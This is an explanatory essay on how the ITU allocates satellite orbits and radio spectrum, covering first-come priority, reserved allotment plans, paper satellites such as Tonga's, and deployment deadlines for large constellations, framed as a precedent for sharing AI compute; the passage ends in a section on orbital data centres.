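# ITU orbit and spectrum allocation as a precedent for coordinating AI compute

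## How the ITU works and why the first to file has priority

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency whose member states write and administer the Radio Regulations, the treaty that governs international use of radio frequencies and the associated satellite orbits. People who want states to share out compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI systems) look to the ITU because rival governments already use it to divide a scarce and valuable resource, and to reserve part of that resource for countries that cannot use it yet. For most satellite frequencies, however, whoever files first has priority.

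### Interference and the geostationary ring

A satellite about 35,786 km above the equator circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it stays over one point on the ground and a fixed dish can remain aimed at it. All such satellites share a single ring, the geostationary orbit.

Radio interference, rather than physical space, limits how many satellites the geostationary ring can hold. A dish collects signals from a cone of sky whose width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. At 12 GHz, a common frequency for satellite television, the wavelength is 2.5 cm, so a 60 cm household dish has a beam almost 3 degrees wide. If two satellites one degree apart send different programmes to the same town on the same frequency, both fall inside that beam and their signals interfere. Larger dishes have narrower beams but still pick up some signal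 from the side. Interference also occurs on the way up, because a ground station aiming at its own satellite sends some power to the neighbouring ones.

Interference between two satellites falls quickly as they move apart. ITU's *Analysis of Compatibility Between GSO Satellite Networks* (2016) gives the drop in decibels as 25 log₁₀(new angle ÷ old angle). Its worked example increases the spacing from 2 degrees to 3. Each satellite may drift by 0.1 degree, so the closest approach grows from 1.8 to 2.8 degrees, and interference drops by 4.8 decibels, to about a third of what it was. Replacing a 1.2-metre ground antenna with a 13-metre one also cuts the interference to a satellite one degree away by about 5 decibels.

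The ring lies 42,164 km from the Earth's centre, so its circumference is about 264,900 km and one degree of it is about 736 km. At a spacing of 2 degrees, the ring has 180 positions for satellites that use the same band and cover the same ground. Neighbours are then nearly 1,500 km apart, too far apart to collide. A single country can use fewer positions, because much of the ring is below its horizon. *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit* (Rao and Szumilo, 2026) puts the edge of reliable service at 76.3 degrees from the point beneath the satellite, so even a place on the equator has only about 153 degrees of ring to choose from, or some 76 positions.

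The orbit can hold more than 180 satellites, because two satellites in different bands can share a position, and two in the same band can sit close together if their beams fall on different parts of the Earth. For 2021, Rao and Szumilo count 321 commercial satellites at 189 of the 360 one-degree longitudes, and 183 government satellites at 130 of them. The satellites cluster over the Americas, Europe and Asia, while long stretches over the open oceans are empty. Scarcity is therefore limited to particular bands in the arcs from which a satellite can cover many people or a lot of income.

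### How an earlier date came to count

International radio law began with interference between stations on land and at sea. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, trace it to conferences between 1903 and 1912, which also dealt with restrictions that kept Marconi operators from communicating with anyone outside the Marconi system. The first radio treaty dates from 1906. States had revised it 38 times by 2024, according to ITU's *WRC-23 Results* (2024), and it now fills more than 2,000 pages. ITU (2024) published the current edition that August, and it took effect on 1 January 2025.

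Under the early treaties, governments sent details of their stations to a central bureau in Berne so that others could avoid the wavelengths in use. The list was meant as information, but in a dispute the government with the earlier date had the stronger case. In 1947 the member states formalized the practice by creating a board to examine and register these notices.

Satellites later came under the same system of notifying and recording frequencies. A conference in 1959 opened the first bands to space research. Another in 1963 added many more bands, provided for satellite communications and extended notification to space services. A third in 1971 added rules for consulting other states in advance. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, the 1971 rules required a notice to reach the board between three years and 90 days before a station began using its frequency.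 If a recorded frequency was not in use, the board could cancel the entry only with the agreement of the state that had made it.

The ITU defends first come, first served as efficient because frequencies go to those with an actual requirement and gaps in the orbit fill as needs arise. This is true only if filings reflect genuine plans. The rule also does little for a country that will have no satellite for thirty years. That objection led to reserved orbital positions and to the promise of "equitable access" in Article 44 of the ITU Constitution.

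### Allocation, allotment and assignment

The Radio Regulations give separate meanings to three words that are near-synonyms in dictionaries. Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Radioreglement 1979*, the Dutch state's publication of the treaty in English, defines all three.

An *allocation* opens a frequency band to a type of service, not to a particular country or company. The Table of Frequency Allocations divides the spectrum from 8.3 kHz to 3,000 GHz among more than forty services, such as satellite broadcasting and aeronautical radio. Some allocations differ between three regions of the world.

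An *allotment* is a channel that a conference enters in an agreed plan for use in one or more named countries or areas. In the satellite plans, an allotment also includes an orbital position. A country can hold an allotment without having a satellite or any prospect of one.

An *assignment* is a national authority's permission for a particular station to use a particular frequency. When the US regulator authorises one satellite to transmit on one channel, it makes an assignment. The first-come rule governs assignments in bands without a plan.

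### A filing from request to register

Suppose a company wants to place a communications satellite at 30 degrees east and transmit to the ground between 10.95 and 11.2 GHz. It must apply through its administration, the government body that files with the ITU for a state and its companies. The administration sends a request for coordination, giving the orbital position, frequencies, power levels and service area, to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's permanent staff for this work in Geneva. Before 2015, the administration had to submit a general description first. The Bureau now draws that description from the request and publishes it.

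The date the Bureau receives the complete request determines the filing's place in the queue. According to *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination* (Karina, 2024), the Bureau then has four months to check that the plan fits the Table of Frequency Allocations, identify whom it might affect and publish the result. Other administrations have four months to comment.

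A mechanical test produces the list of those to consult. For the band in this example, the treaty text that ITU members adopted in 2015 sets an arc of 6 degrees on either side of the proposed position. Any network of the relevant services goes on the list if it overlaps in frequency and sits between 24 and 36 degrees east, up to about 4,400 km away along the ring. The arc is 7 degrees in the lower bands around 4 and 6 GHz, and 8 to 16 degrees in several higher ones.

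Where no arc applies, ITU members must coordinate if a new network would raise the background noise in a receiving system by more than 6% (ΔT/T > 6%). Engineers express this noise as a temperature, T, and ΔT is the increase. For a system with a noise temperature of 200 kelvin, the threshold is a rise of 12 kelvin. An administration whose satellite lies outside the arc can use the same threshold to demand a place in the talks.

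The two systems may still be compatible when ΔT/T exceeds the threshold, because ΔT/T leaves out the strength of the signal the receiver is meant to pick up. Engineers therefore often negotiate using a finer measure, the ratio of the wanted signal to the interfering one. The ITU gives the usual requirement as C/I = C/N + K, where C is the wanted signal, I the interference, N the noise, and K generally between 12.2 and 14 decibels. The interference must therefore be at least K below the noise, which limits it to 6% of the noise when K is 12.2 decibels and 4% when K is 14.

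Earlier networks have priority because each new network is tested against them. The newcomer must coordinate with networks already in the Master International Frequency Register (the Master Register) and with those whose requests reached the Bureau earlier. A satellite that exists only as a filing can therefore have priority over one that is ready for launch.

The earlier filer cannot veto a later one. The Radio Regulations require both sides to make every possible effort to overcome any difficulties between them. The ITU says this clause is meant to ease the newcomer's entry. The parties can divide the band, reshape a beam, lower the power or use different polarisations. Moving the satellite along the geostationary orbit is difficult because it brings the satellite closer to another neighbour, which can require a new round of coordination.

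Once the talks are over, the administration notifies the Bureau of the final characteristics. The Bureau checks them against the Table again and looks for the necessary agreements. If some are missing, it can calculate the probability of harmful interference instead. If the result is favourable, the Bureau records the assignment in the Master Register. If the talks failed, the administration can still have the assignment recorded, provided it shows that it tried to reach agreement and undertakes to remove any harmful interference that results. An assignment that does not fit the Table can be recorded for information only, without recognition.

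The administration must bring the frequencies into use within seven years of the coordination request, under ITU's *Bringing into Use and Suspension of Space Services Frequency Assignments* (2020). For a geostationary network, this means keeping a satellite that can transmit or receive on those frequencies at the notified position for 90 consecutive days. An entry made before launch is provisional, and the Bureau cancels it if the administration does not confirm that the frequencies have been brought into use. The Radio Regulations Board, a small elected body that rules on disputed cases, can extend the deadline for force majeure or when another satellite on the same rocket has delayed the launch.

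After that, the administration may suspend use for up to three years without losing protection. If reliable information suggests that a satellite is not at the position listed in the Register, the Bureau asks for an explanation. After two unanswered reminders, the Board decides whether to keep the entry. The Board can remove it without the consent of the state concerned, which its predecessor needed in 1971. These powers have not eliminated paper satellites, which are filed systems that hold a place in the queue without being built.

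### What an entry is worth

An entry in the Master Register obliges other administrations to take the assignment into account when they make their own, and gives the holder a recognised claim to protection from harmful interference. The claim has no expiry date. According to the legal analysis in the chapter *Orbits and the ITU*, an administration can keep a position for its exclusive use indefinitely, but only while it is using that position.

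An ITU entry does not confer ownership. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating any part of space, so no one can own an orbital longitude, and as Rao and Szumilo point out, no international market prices them. An entry also doesn't provide a satellite, a launch or the money for either. National regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States or Ofcom in the United Kingdom, issue the licences to operate, according to SatNews' *The Radio Regulations Treaty* (2026). Even a company whose ITU filings are in order still needs permission from each country where it wants to sell its service.

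### Why states comply, and where the incentive stops

The Radio Regulations legally bind member states, but the ITU cannot send inspectors or impose fines. Its strongest sanction against a state is to withdraw recognition from an entry. States comply mainly because interference harms both sides. If an administration ignores a neighbour's earlier filing and puts a satellite a degree away on the same frequency over the same ground, each signal disrupts the other, and the administration is left with an expensive satellite that few customers can receive.

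Repeated disputes strengthen the incentive. An administration with many satellites is the earlier filer in some disputes and the later filer in others, so it has an interest in everyone respecting the Register. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra make a related argument about future settlements on Mars, where they expect mutual vulnerability to force even fierce competitors to agree on technical standards. They note that on Earth, failing to agree typically causes only inefficiency.

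The United States accepts the ITU's rules because they serve its interests, but it keeps some room for cases where they might not. In *Written Testimony of Grace Koh*, Koh (2026), who led the American delegation to the ITU's 2019 treaty conference, told a Senate subcommittee that no country can get the full value of its spectrum and satellites without agreed international rules. Koh added that manufacturers gain when countries open the same bands to the same services, because they can build one product for many markets. Yet the United States typically signs each revision of the treaty with reservations or declarations that protect its own law and the powers of its regulators.

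The incentive is weaker when interference harms only one side. A ground transmitter that drowns out satellite navigation over a region does its operator little harm, particularly if that operator does not depend on the signal there. In November 2024 the Radio Regulations Board considered a growing number of reports of harmful interference to navigation satellites, and the Bureau's director called the issue serious (ITU, *Summary of Decisions of the 97th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board*, 2024). Military radio is another gap, because the ITU Constitution leaves states their freedom over it.

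The risk of mutual interference gives states a reason to keep their signals apart, but it doesn't deter an administration from claiming more positions than it needs. Filings that never become satellites emit nothing, so the administration suffers no interference in return. The risk also doesn't determine who should have which position, because two satellites at a safe distance work equally well whether they belong to one rich country or to two different countries.

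## The campaign for reserved positions and the plans it produced

Developing countries began to challenge first-come, first-served allocation before most of them had any use for an orbital position. In 1971, only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch a communications satellite into geostationary orbit (Levy, *Institutional Perspectives on the Allocation of Space Orbital Resources*, 1984). According to the Space Studies Institute, an ITU conference that year resolved that all countries had equal rights to the orbit and its frequencies, and that both were limited natural resources.

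Two years later ITU members wrote the idea into their treaty. Article 33 of the 1973 ITU convention required them to use frequencies and the geostationary orbit efficiently and economically, so that countries could have equitable access to both "according to their needs and the technical facilities at their disposal". A country without satellites or ground stations had few such facilities, so this wording gave it little basis to object if others filled the orbit first.

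### The Bogotá Declaration

Some equatorial states claimed the orbit itself. According to the Space Studies Institute, Colombia told a committee of the UN General Assembly in 1975 that states could exercise sovereignty over the part of the orbit above them. In late 1976 Colombia hosted a meeting in Bogotá, where it signed a declaration with Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire. Brazil's delegate signed as an observer.

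In the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976; copy from JAXA, the Japanese space agency), the signatories argued that the ring exists only because of the Earth's gravity, so it is a natural resource of the Earth and not part of outer space. UN resolutions recognise each state's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources, so the signatories claimed that each equatorial state owned the segment above its territory. Anyone who wanted to keep a satellite there needed that state's permission, and satellites already in place had no right to stay. The segments above the high seas would be the common heritage of mankind, and satellites in other orbits could pass freely.

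The obstacle was the ban on appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* (Denver Journal of International Law & Policy) quotes. The declaration's signatories answered that the treaty does not define outer space, so nothing established that the geostationary orbit was part of outer space. They added that the space powers were already appropriating the orbit by filling it.

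The complaint about the space powers had some merit, but the legal argument was weak. Every orbit around the Earth depends on the Earth's gravity, including the Moon's, and Article II expressly covers the Moon. Lawyers disagree about where outer space begins, but the boundaries they usually propose are around 100 km up, far below the geostationary ring. The claim also offered little to developing countries away from the equator. Bolivia, for instance, would have had to ask Brazil or Colombia for the positions closest to overhead.

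The space powers rejected the declaration. At a 1977 ITU conference, the equatorial states said they were not bound by its decisions on satellites in their segments, but this did not change how the ITU handled filings. Colombia was still making statements on the subject at the ITU's 2015 conference, where 17 states, including the United States, Germany and Japan, replied that the conference could not recognise such claims.

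### Equitable access in Article 44

The demand for fairness had more success than the claim to territory. When members rewrote the ITU convention in 1982, they dropped the reference to technical facilities and required equitable access to take account of "the special needs of the developing countries and the geographical situation of particular countries". Equatorial states could read the mention of geography as a concession to them, but the 17 states denied in 2015 that this wording gives anyone preferential rights.

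The same words now appear in Article 44 of the ITU Constitution. A 1998 amendment extended them from the geostationary orbit to all orbits associated with radio frequencies, including low orbits, although no plan reserves capacity there.

Under Article 44, member states must "bear in mind" that the resources are limited and use them in line with the Radio Regulations. The article contains no test of what is equitable and does not give any country a position. A state that wanted a secure position therefore needed a plan that reserved one for it.

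### The television plans

Satellite television was the easiest place to begin because few satellites yet broadcast to homes and early users had little to lose. In 1977 an ITU conference adopted an a priori plan, a table that reserves rights for states before they can use them. It gave each country in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania an orbital position, a set of channels near 12 GHz and a beam aimed at its own territory. Most European countries got five channels. Countries in the Americas adopted their own plan in 1983.

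Planners saved space in orbit by assigning several countries to the same position. In the plan as ITU members revised it in 2000, Austria, Germany, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Equatorial Guinea and Namibia share 18.8 degrees west. A beam aimed at Namibia does not reach Germany, and neighbouring countries can avoid interference by using different channels or polarisations.

Administrations could also add networks beyond their national entries, and these additions have eroded the reservations. If an affected state did not object in time, the ITU treated its silence as agreement. ITU (2023), a status report to the organization's governing Council, gives each country's remaining protection as a margin in decibels. Interference is at the planned limit when the margin is zero and above the limit when the margin is negative. Uganda's worst margin for signals from the satellite fell from +3.6 dB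 in 2000 to −22.3 dB by May 2023, which puts the calculated interference at about 170 times the limit.

Most of the states that added networks had not campaigned for a plan. The national figures in ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) add up to 125 such networks for Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania in March 2025. Luxembourg had 14 and Japan had nine, while no country in sub-Saharan Africa had any.

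In 2019 ITU members allowed the worst-affected states to apply to replace their degraded entries in the plan. The Radiocommunication Bureau identified 55 eligible administrations, and 45 applied. By the end of the 2023 conference, 41 had new entries. Forty of these were replacements, and the other was South Sudan's first entry. Uganda moved from 17 degrees east to 26.6 degrees west, where its worst margin was about −4.7 decibels in 2023, far better than before. The 2023 conference also required explicit agreement to any further loss of protection beyond a set tolerance.

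### The dispute over a wider plan

In 1979 developing countries won a commitment to consider planning for other satellite services. Resolution 3 of that year's ITU conference provided for another conference to look for ways to guarantee equitable access in practice. It was later scheduled for two sessions, in 1985 and 1988.

Latecomers worried about cost and availability. A late entrant bears the technical constraints and the cost of protecting earlier networks, and Levy quotes Srirangan, the Indian government's wireless adviser, asking why a country with few resources should carry that burden if its right to the orbit was equal. The worry about availability centred on the 6/4 GHz bands, where satellites receive near 6 GHz and transmit near 4 GHz. These bands suited poor countries because the equipment was cheap and weather disturbs the signals relatively little, but they were also the most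 crowded. In a resolution reproduced in the United Nations' *Equitable use of the radio-frequency spectrum and the geostationary orbit*, ministers from the Andean countries described the 1985 session as a chance to defend equitable use against the "acquisitive" position of industrialised countries.

The United States and other early users replied that the existing system had not shut anyone out. According to Levy, no ITU member seeking a position for a domestic or international communications satellite had failed to get access through coordination. In one dispute over the Indian Ocean region, the shared satellite organisation INTELSAT relaxed its interference limits to make room for national systems.

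This was accurate in 1984 but weak as a defence, because Srirangan had complained about the cost of coordination, not outright refusal. Most of the countries concerned had also not yet applied, so their access was untested. The American regulator had begun to warn that it might not have a position for every qualified applicant. It had drawn up two plans for domestic satellites, the second with much closer spacing. The shortage was therefore real, but better technology could relieve it.

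Early users also predicted that reserved positions would lie idle while others could have used them, and that a plan would lock in the technology available when states signed it.

Levy, a Washington lawyer, also objected that a plan with one position per country had no natural place for shared organisations such as INTELSAT. Almost every country obtained its satellite links from these organisations, whose member states set policy jointly. Levy also doubted the motives of the most vocal advocates, India, Indonesia and Brazil. In his view, they wanted to build regional influence in competition with INTELSAT and played on the fears of poorer countries. Even if he was right about those three, the poorer countries could still have had good reason to want a reservation.

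### Appendix 30B

In a compromise at the 1988 session, states adopted a plan for a few bands used by the fixed-satellite service, which links satellites with ground stations at fixed points, and left the other bands to be assigned in the order that states filed for them. The plan is Appendix 30B of the Radio Regulations.

| Bands | Satellite to ground | Ground to satellite | Width in each direction |
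|---|---|---|---|
| 6/4 GHz | 4,500–4,800 MHz | 6,725–7,025 MHz | 300 MHz |
| 13/10–11 GHz | 10.70–10.95 and 11.20–11.45 GHz | 12.75–13.25 GHz | 500 MHz |

Early users gave up little because their satellites mainly used neighbouring frequencies, such as 3,700–4,200 MHz, which stayed outside the plan. The range from 10.95 to 11.2 GHz, for example, lies between two planned bands, but satellites transmitting in it still join the first-come, first-served queue.

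Each national allotment consists of an orbital position, 800 MHz of bandwidth in each direction and a service area limited to the country's own territory. States were treated only approximately equally, because overseas territories have allotments too. The United States is the filing administration for 13 entries in the 6/4 GHz table. Twelve of them, all at 159 degrees west, serve Alaska, Hawaii and Pacific islands, including some that are now independent.

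In the 1988 version, each allotment had a nominal position within a wider arc. While the allotment was unused, the ITU could move it along the arc to make room for another country's satellite. The ITU could move it less as the country's own project advanced, and not at all once its satellite was operating. This partly answered the criticism that the system was rigid, since a reservation did not have to block one exact point for decades. Members abolished the arcs in 2007, and an allotment now has a single nominal position.

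The planners spaced the allotments so that each country's signal would be at least 21 decibels stronger than all interference combined, a ratio of about 126 to 1. The target was 25 decibels, or about 316 to 1, against any single source of interference. Both targets apply in clear conditions, without losses from rain.

Before a country can use its allotment for a satellite, its administration must convert the allotment into an assignment by sending the Bureau the technical details of a real system. According to an ITU training document, the Bureau enters the assignment in a List attached to the plan, and the assignment is then protected against systems submitted later. Finally, the administration notifies the Bureau of the assignment for recording in the Master Register. A design that exceeds the allotment, for example by covering neighbouring countries, can require agreement from the states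 it affects.

### Who has used the reserved bands

Few states have converted their allotments. ITU's 2023 report lists about 230 allotments for each pair of bands. By May 2023, nine allotments at 6/4 GHz had become assignments, held by Bulgaria, France, Israel and Romania. At 13/10–11 GHz, 15 had become assignments, held by the same four states plus Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United States. No African state had converted one. After 35 years, at most 7% of the allotments in either pair of bands had been used for their original purpose.

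The prediction that reserved positions would lie idle was therefore largely correct. The restriction to national coverage is probably one reason, because a satellite costs the same whether or not it may serve neighbouring countries, and a small country's own market rarely covers the cost.

The bands were still used, however, because the rules allow uses other than the allotments. An ITU conference document reproduces what appears to be the original wording. Under that wording, an administration that wanted something different from its allotment generally had to stay within national coverage, and had to convert the allotment first if that could meet the need. The 2007 revision replaced these uses with "additional systems". An ITU training document confirms that an administration can now file for such a system and keep its allotment. Additional systems gain protection in the order their filings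 arrive, so filing order also matters in the reserved bands.

By May 2023 the List contained 45 networks at 6/4 GHz and 126 at 13/10–11 GHz. These totals, added up from the national figures in ITU's report, include converted allotments and some satellites that predate the plan. China, India and Russia had 23 of the 45. In the higher bands, France had 28 of the 126, including 12 filed for the European operator Eutelsat, and Russia had 19, including two for the shared organisation Intersputnik. India had 11 networks across both groups and Brazil had five, so these two leading advocates of the plan gained access to the reserved bands without converting their own allotments.

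The filings also give some support to Levy's case for shared systems. The only African entries are two networks in each group, which Côte d'Ivoire filed for the regional organisation RASCOM. Saudi Arabia filed seven networks in all for Arabsat. But a shared system can safely replace a national position only while its members control it, and INTELSAT, another shared system, became a private company in 2001.

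The additional networks have weakened some of the unused allotments. ITU considers most of them only slightly degraded, and the damage is much milder than in the television plan, but some countries have lost nearly all their protection. In the higher bands, Malawi's worst ratio of signal to interference was −9 decibels in 2023, against a target of +21. At −9 decibels, interference is about eight times as strong as the signal. The report attributes the degradation of 23 allotments in those bands, including Malawi's and nine others in Africa, to agreement by silence.

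The prediction about frozen technology was also partly right. The plan is based on ground dishes 5.5 metres across at 6/4 GHz and 2.7 metres at 13/10–11 GHz. ITU acknowledged in 2025 that these sizes are out of date, even though members had revised the technical basis in 2007. Many users now want much smaller dishes, which are more exposed to interference. A country that builds exactly what its allotment allows may therefore offer a service that few customers want. Administrations can use newer designs by filing additional systems, but they then lose the main advantage of a reservation, which is not having to queue.

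### Repairs to Appendix 30B

The 2007 revision updated the procedures and technical criteria, and the Bureau has applied it to filings since 17 November of that year. It made the bands easier to use, but the growing number of additional systems made it harder to find room for new allotments. This was a problem for states that had joined the ITU after 1988 and so had no place in the original plan. Seven of them, including Croatia, Georgia and South Sudan, applied for allotments after the 2019 conference. Every position they proposed conflicted with another country's rights, so they had to negotiate or change their designs. In 2022 the Radio Regulations Board adopted interim measures to help them.

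In 2019 members also created a special procedure, Resolution 170, to improve access for countries with no network of their own in these bands. According to ITU, the Bureau had received no requests under it as of March 2025. The procedure is simpler, but it does not cover the cost of a satellite. In 2023 members tightened the rules on treating silence as agreement and gave states a way to restore degraded allotments, which two administrations had used successfully by March 2025.

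By then the seven applicants had allotments. Eritrea, Estonia, Latvia, Saint Lucia, Tajikistan, Timor-Leste and Turkmenistan still had none, nor did Palestine. The 2023 conference told the Bureau to contact all eight and help them identify positions if they wished to apply.

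## Unused filings, deployment deadlines and data centres in orbit, 1988 to 2026

For decades, an administration could take a place in the ITU's queue without paying a fee or showing that it could afford a satellite. In 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people and no satellites, used these rules to claim sixteen positions in geostationary orbit.

### Tonga's sixteen positions

The plan came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at INTELSAT. According to van Fossen (1999), in *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga’s Satellite Venture*, Nilson had noticed that INTELSAT was not claiming orbital positions over the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had licensed his own company for two positions but withdrew its permission in 1985 because the company had not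 committed enough capital, a test the ITU did not apply.

In April 1988 Tonga's acting prime minister authorised Nilson to set up a company, Tongasat, as the kingdom's exclusive agent. The government would invest nothing and take half the net income. The king's daughter became the largest shareholder. Tonga filed for the sixteen positions in March 1990, almost 9% of the 180 that a two-degree spacing allows. Tongasat hoped to lease each for about $2 million a year. The government's proposed share would have raised public revenue by about a quarter.

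INTELSAT asked the ITU to change its rules, and five of its member countries protested that Tonga was hoarding orbital positions to lease them at speculative prices. In June 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six positions and give up the other ten. It soon added three more, and with nine it was the sixth-largest claimant in the world.

Some of the positions came into use. Three Americans had formed a company, Rimsat, for this purpose. It leased positions from Tongasat and arranged to fill them with Russian satellites, which cost less than a third as much as Western ones. The first, an older satellite moved to 134 degrees east, began commercial service in September 1993.

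The largest known payment came from China. The Supreme Court of Tonga's *Public Service Association Incorporation v Kingdom of Tonga* (2018) describes how Tongasat discovered in 2006 that a Chinese state agency had put a satellite at 130 degrees east, where Tonga had priority. Tonga gave up its priority, and China paid $49.9 million in two instalments, in 2008 and 2011, which it insisted on calling grant aid. Orbital positions have no open market, so the payment is a rare indication of what priority can be worth. Tonga's priority did not, however, stop China from occupying the position before negotiating.

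Critics saw the venture as an abuse of the rules. In *A Lost Connection*, a legal article from around 2000, Roberts calls Tonga the most notorious case of filing for orbital positions in order to sell them, and argues that even six positions were far more than the country itself needed. Papua New Guinea and Gibraltar later made similar arrangements with American satellite manufacturers.

Tonga can also be defended. US-owned satellites occupied almost half of the geostationary positions, and INTELSAT, which accused Tonga of profiteering, aimed for an annual return of at least 14% for its own shareholders. Tongasat charged considerably less than the established operators, and van Fossen attributes most governments' hostility to those lower prices. Opinion was still divided a decade later, when Tonga appeared to have moved a salvaged satellite into one of its positions to keep the slot. One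 commentator in Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) questioned why Tonga needed nine positions, while another gave Tongasat credit for trying to use one.

Larger states were free to do everything Tonga did, so the charge of abuse is a complaint about the rules. But the venture is a poor example of equitable access. Giving one small country sixteen positions would have left fewer for all the others, and little of the money reached ordinary Tongans. Van Fossen found that the venture benefited members of the ruling elite and contributed little to the country's development. Of the $49.9 million from China, 93% went to Tongasat or towards Tongasat's debts to the government, which led Tonga's Public Service Association to sue.

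### Contracts, fees and auctions

Tonga found satellites for some of its filings, but many other filings remained paper satellites. Roberts explains that these multiplied because a filing cost little, a valid registration could be worth a great deal, and everyone knew there were more applications than positions. Companies therefore filed for more than they needed, to be sure of getting enough. The extra filings made the shortage worse for later applicants, who had to coordinate with all of these systems. The number of negotiations can grow faster than the number of filings. Ten networks that all affect one another need up to 45 negotiations, and twenty need up to 190.

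In 1997 ITU members began to require evidence of a real project, including the dates of the contracts with the satellite's manufacturer and the launch company. This helped separate serious projects from speculative ones, but Roberts expected it to reduce the number of filings only slightly. A speculator could still file first and look for a customer before the evidence was due.

In 1998 ITU members decided that the organisation should charge for some of its services, and it now charges for satellite filings. The fee is meant to recover the cost of processing and does not depend on the value of the orbital position, so it is a small obstacle to a company hoping for a right worth tens of millions of dollars.

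An ITU committee had also considered requiring a deposit, refundable once the satellite was launched. The United States questioned how large it should be, who would administer it and whether the ITU had the authority to demand it. Roberts adds that a deposit large enough to deter speculators would also tie up money that genuine projects need. An annual charge on registered positions would avoid this, but governments would have to agree on the value of each position and keep revising it as technology and demand changed.

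Roberts preferred that the ITU auction commercial orbital positions and frequencies to companies, governments and international organisations. A winner would pay once, hold priority for 20 to 30 years and be free to resell or divide the rights. Disputes would go to binding arbitration. Nobody would gain by claiming positions cheaply and leaving them empty, because the price would already reflect their value. Military and public-service satellites, such as those for weather forecasting, could stay outside the auction. To indicate the possible revenue, Roberts cited five British wireless licences that had raised $35.5 billion, but acknowledged that ITU rights are weaker than national licences.

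One objection to auctions is that they favour rich states and their companies. A country that arrived too late under the first-come rule could be outbid at auction and still have no position. Roberts answers that the ITU could distribute the surplus income to its members by population, which would give poor countries money from positions they cannot use. An idle allotment under Appendix 30B, the plan that reserves positions for fixed satellite links, gives them no such income.

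That answer depends on who controls the proceeds. Roberts also suggests distributing them partly by gross domestic product, which would return much of the money to the countries that won the auctions. Roberts would weight each country's vote on the auction rules by its share of world output, replacing the ITU's one vote per state. Poor countries would then give up their claim to the orbit for a payment whose terms they could not control. They hold most of the votes today and have had little reason to accept this trade, and the ITU has not adopted auctions.

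### Resolution 35 and China's two filings

In the 2010s the problem of unused filings spread from the geostationary orbit to low orbit. A satellite at 500 km circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and soon passes out of a customer's view, so continuous service requires hundreds or thousands of satellites. A single filing can cover all of them, and at first an operator could secure the entire filing by putting one satellite into use within the ordinary seven-year limit.

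ITU members closed this gap in 2019 with Resolution 35, which sets further deadlines for non-geostationary satellites in the main broadband bands. Once the first satellite is in use, the operator must have 10% of the constellation in orbit within nine years of filing, 50% within twelve and all of it within fourteen.

An operator that misses one of these later deadlines keeps part of its filing. At the 10% deadline, the ITU reduces the recorded constellation to no more than ten times the number of satellites in orbit. At the 50% deadline, the limit is twice the number in orbit, and at the last deadline, it equals the number in orbit.

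In December 2025 China filed for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. Assuming their frequencies fall under Resolution 35, China faces these deadlines:

| Deadline | Required share | Satellites per filing | Both filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2032 | First satellite | 1 | 2 |
| December 2034 | 10% | about 9,670 | about 19,340 |
| December 2037 | 50% | 48,357 | 96,714 |
| December 2039 | 100% | 96,714 | 193,428 |

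China would have to add about 77,000 satellites in three years, or about 70 a day, to get from the 10% to the 50% mark. It would then have to add more than 130 a day over the last two years, not counting replacements for satellites that fail or wear out.

If one of the constellations had only 500 satellites in orbit in December 2034, the ITU would reduce its filing from 96,714 satellites to 5,000. If 2,000 were in orbit three years later, the filing would fall to 4,000, and in December 2039 it would fall to the number then in orbit. China could file again for the satellites it had lost, but the new filing would rank behind all earlier ones. If the constellation had no satellite in use by December 2032, the whole filing would lapse.

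Resolution 35 therefore prevents an operator from holding a vast claim indefinitely with only a few satellites. It does much less to discourage the claim itself, because an operator that overstates its constellation mostly loses the rights to satellites it never built. With one satellite in use by 2032, China could keep each filing at full size until the end of 2034, and for those nine years later applicants would have to take all 96,714 satellites into account.

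Small states can file on this scale too. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites, many times the number then in orbit.

### The dispute over access to low orbit

Satellites in low orbit interfere with each other when two of them line up as seen from the ground, because a dish aimed at one also picks up the other. With tens of thousands of satellites overhead, this happens often. To avoid interference, one operator can change frequency, serve the customer from a different satellite or briefly stop transmitting. The later filer generally has to make the adjustment unless the two operators agree to share it.

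Brazil and Saudi Arabia are trying to secure access for developing states before the largest constellations take all the early places. They can appeal to Article 44 of the ITU Constitution, whose promise of equitable access has covered low orbits since 1998. But they can't copy the older geostationary plans, in which planners could match each position with a country because it stays over one region. A low satellite passes over much of the world, so a reservation in low orbit would have to take another form, such as a block of frequencies or a limit on the interference that any one constellation may cause.

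ITU members will next revise the Radio Regulations at the World Radiocommunication Conference in 2027. The agenda includes equitable access to several bands between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz for satellite links with fixed points on the ground. Members will decide whether to adopt technical or regulatory measures for these bands.

Operators have made little use of these frequencies so far, which should make agreement easier, as it did for satellite television in 1977. But an agreement would also be worth less, because today's large constellations mostly rely on lower frequencies, between about 10 and 30 GHz, where they would keep their priority. Rain also weakens signals more at 40 or 50 GHz, a particular drawback for tropical countries. Opponents of reservations can also point out that few states have used their allotments under Appendix 30B.

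### Starmind and the limits of the ITU's authority

On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for up to one million satellites that would work as data centres in orbit. SpaceX had applied on 30 January for altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km (FCC, 2026), but the approval covers only 500 to 1,002 km. The company already plans 42,000 satellites for Starlink, its broadband network (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

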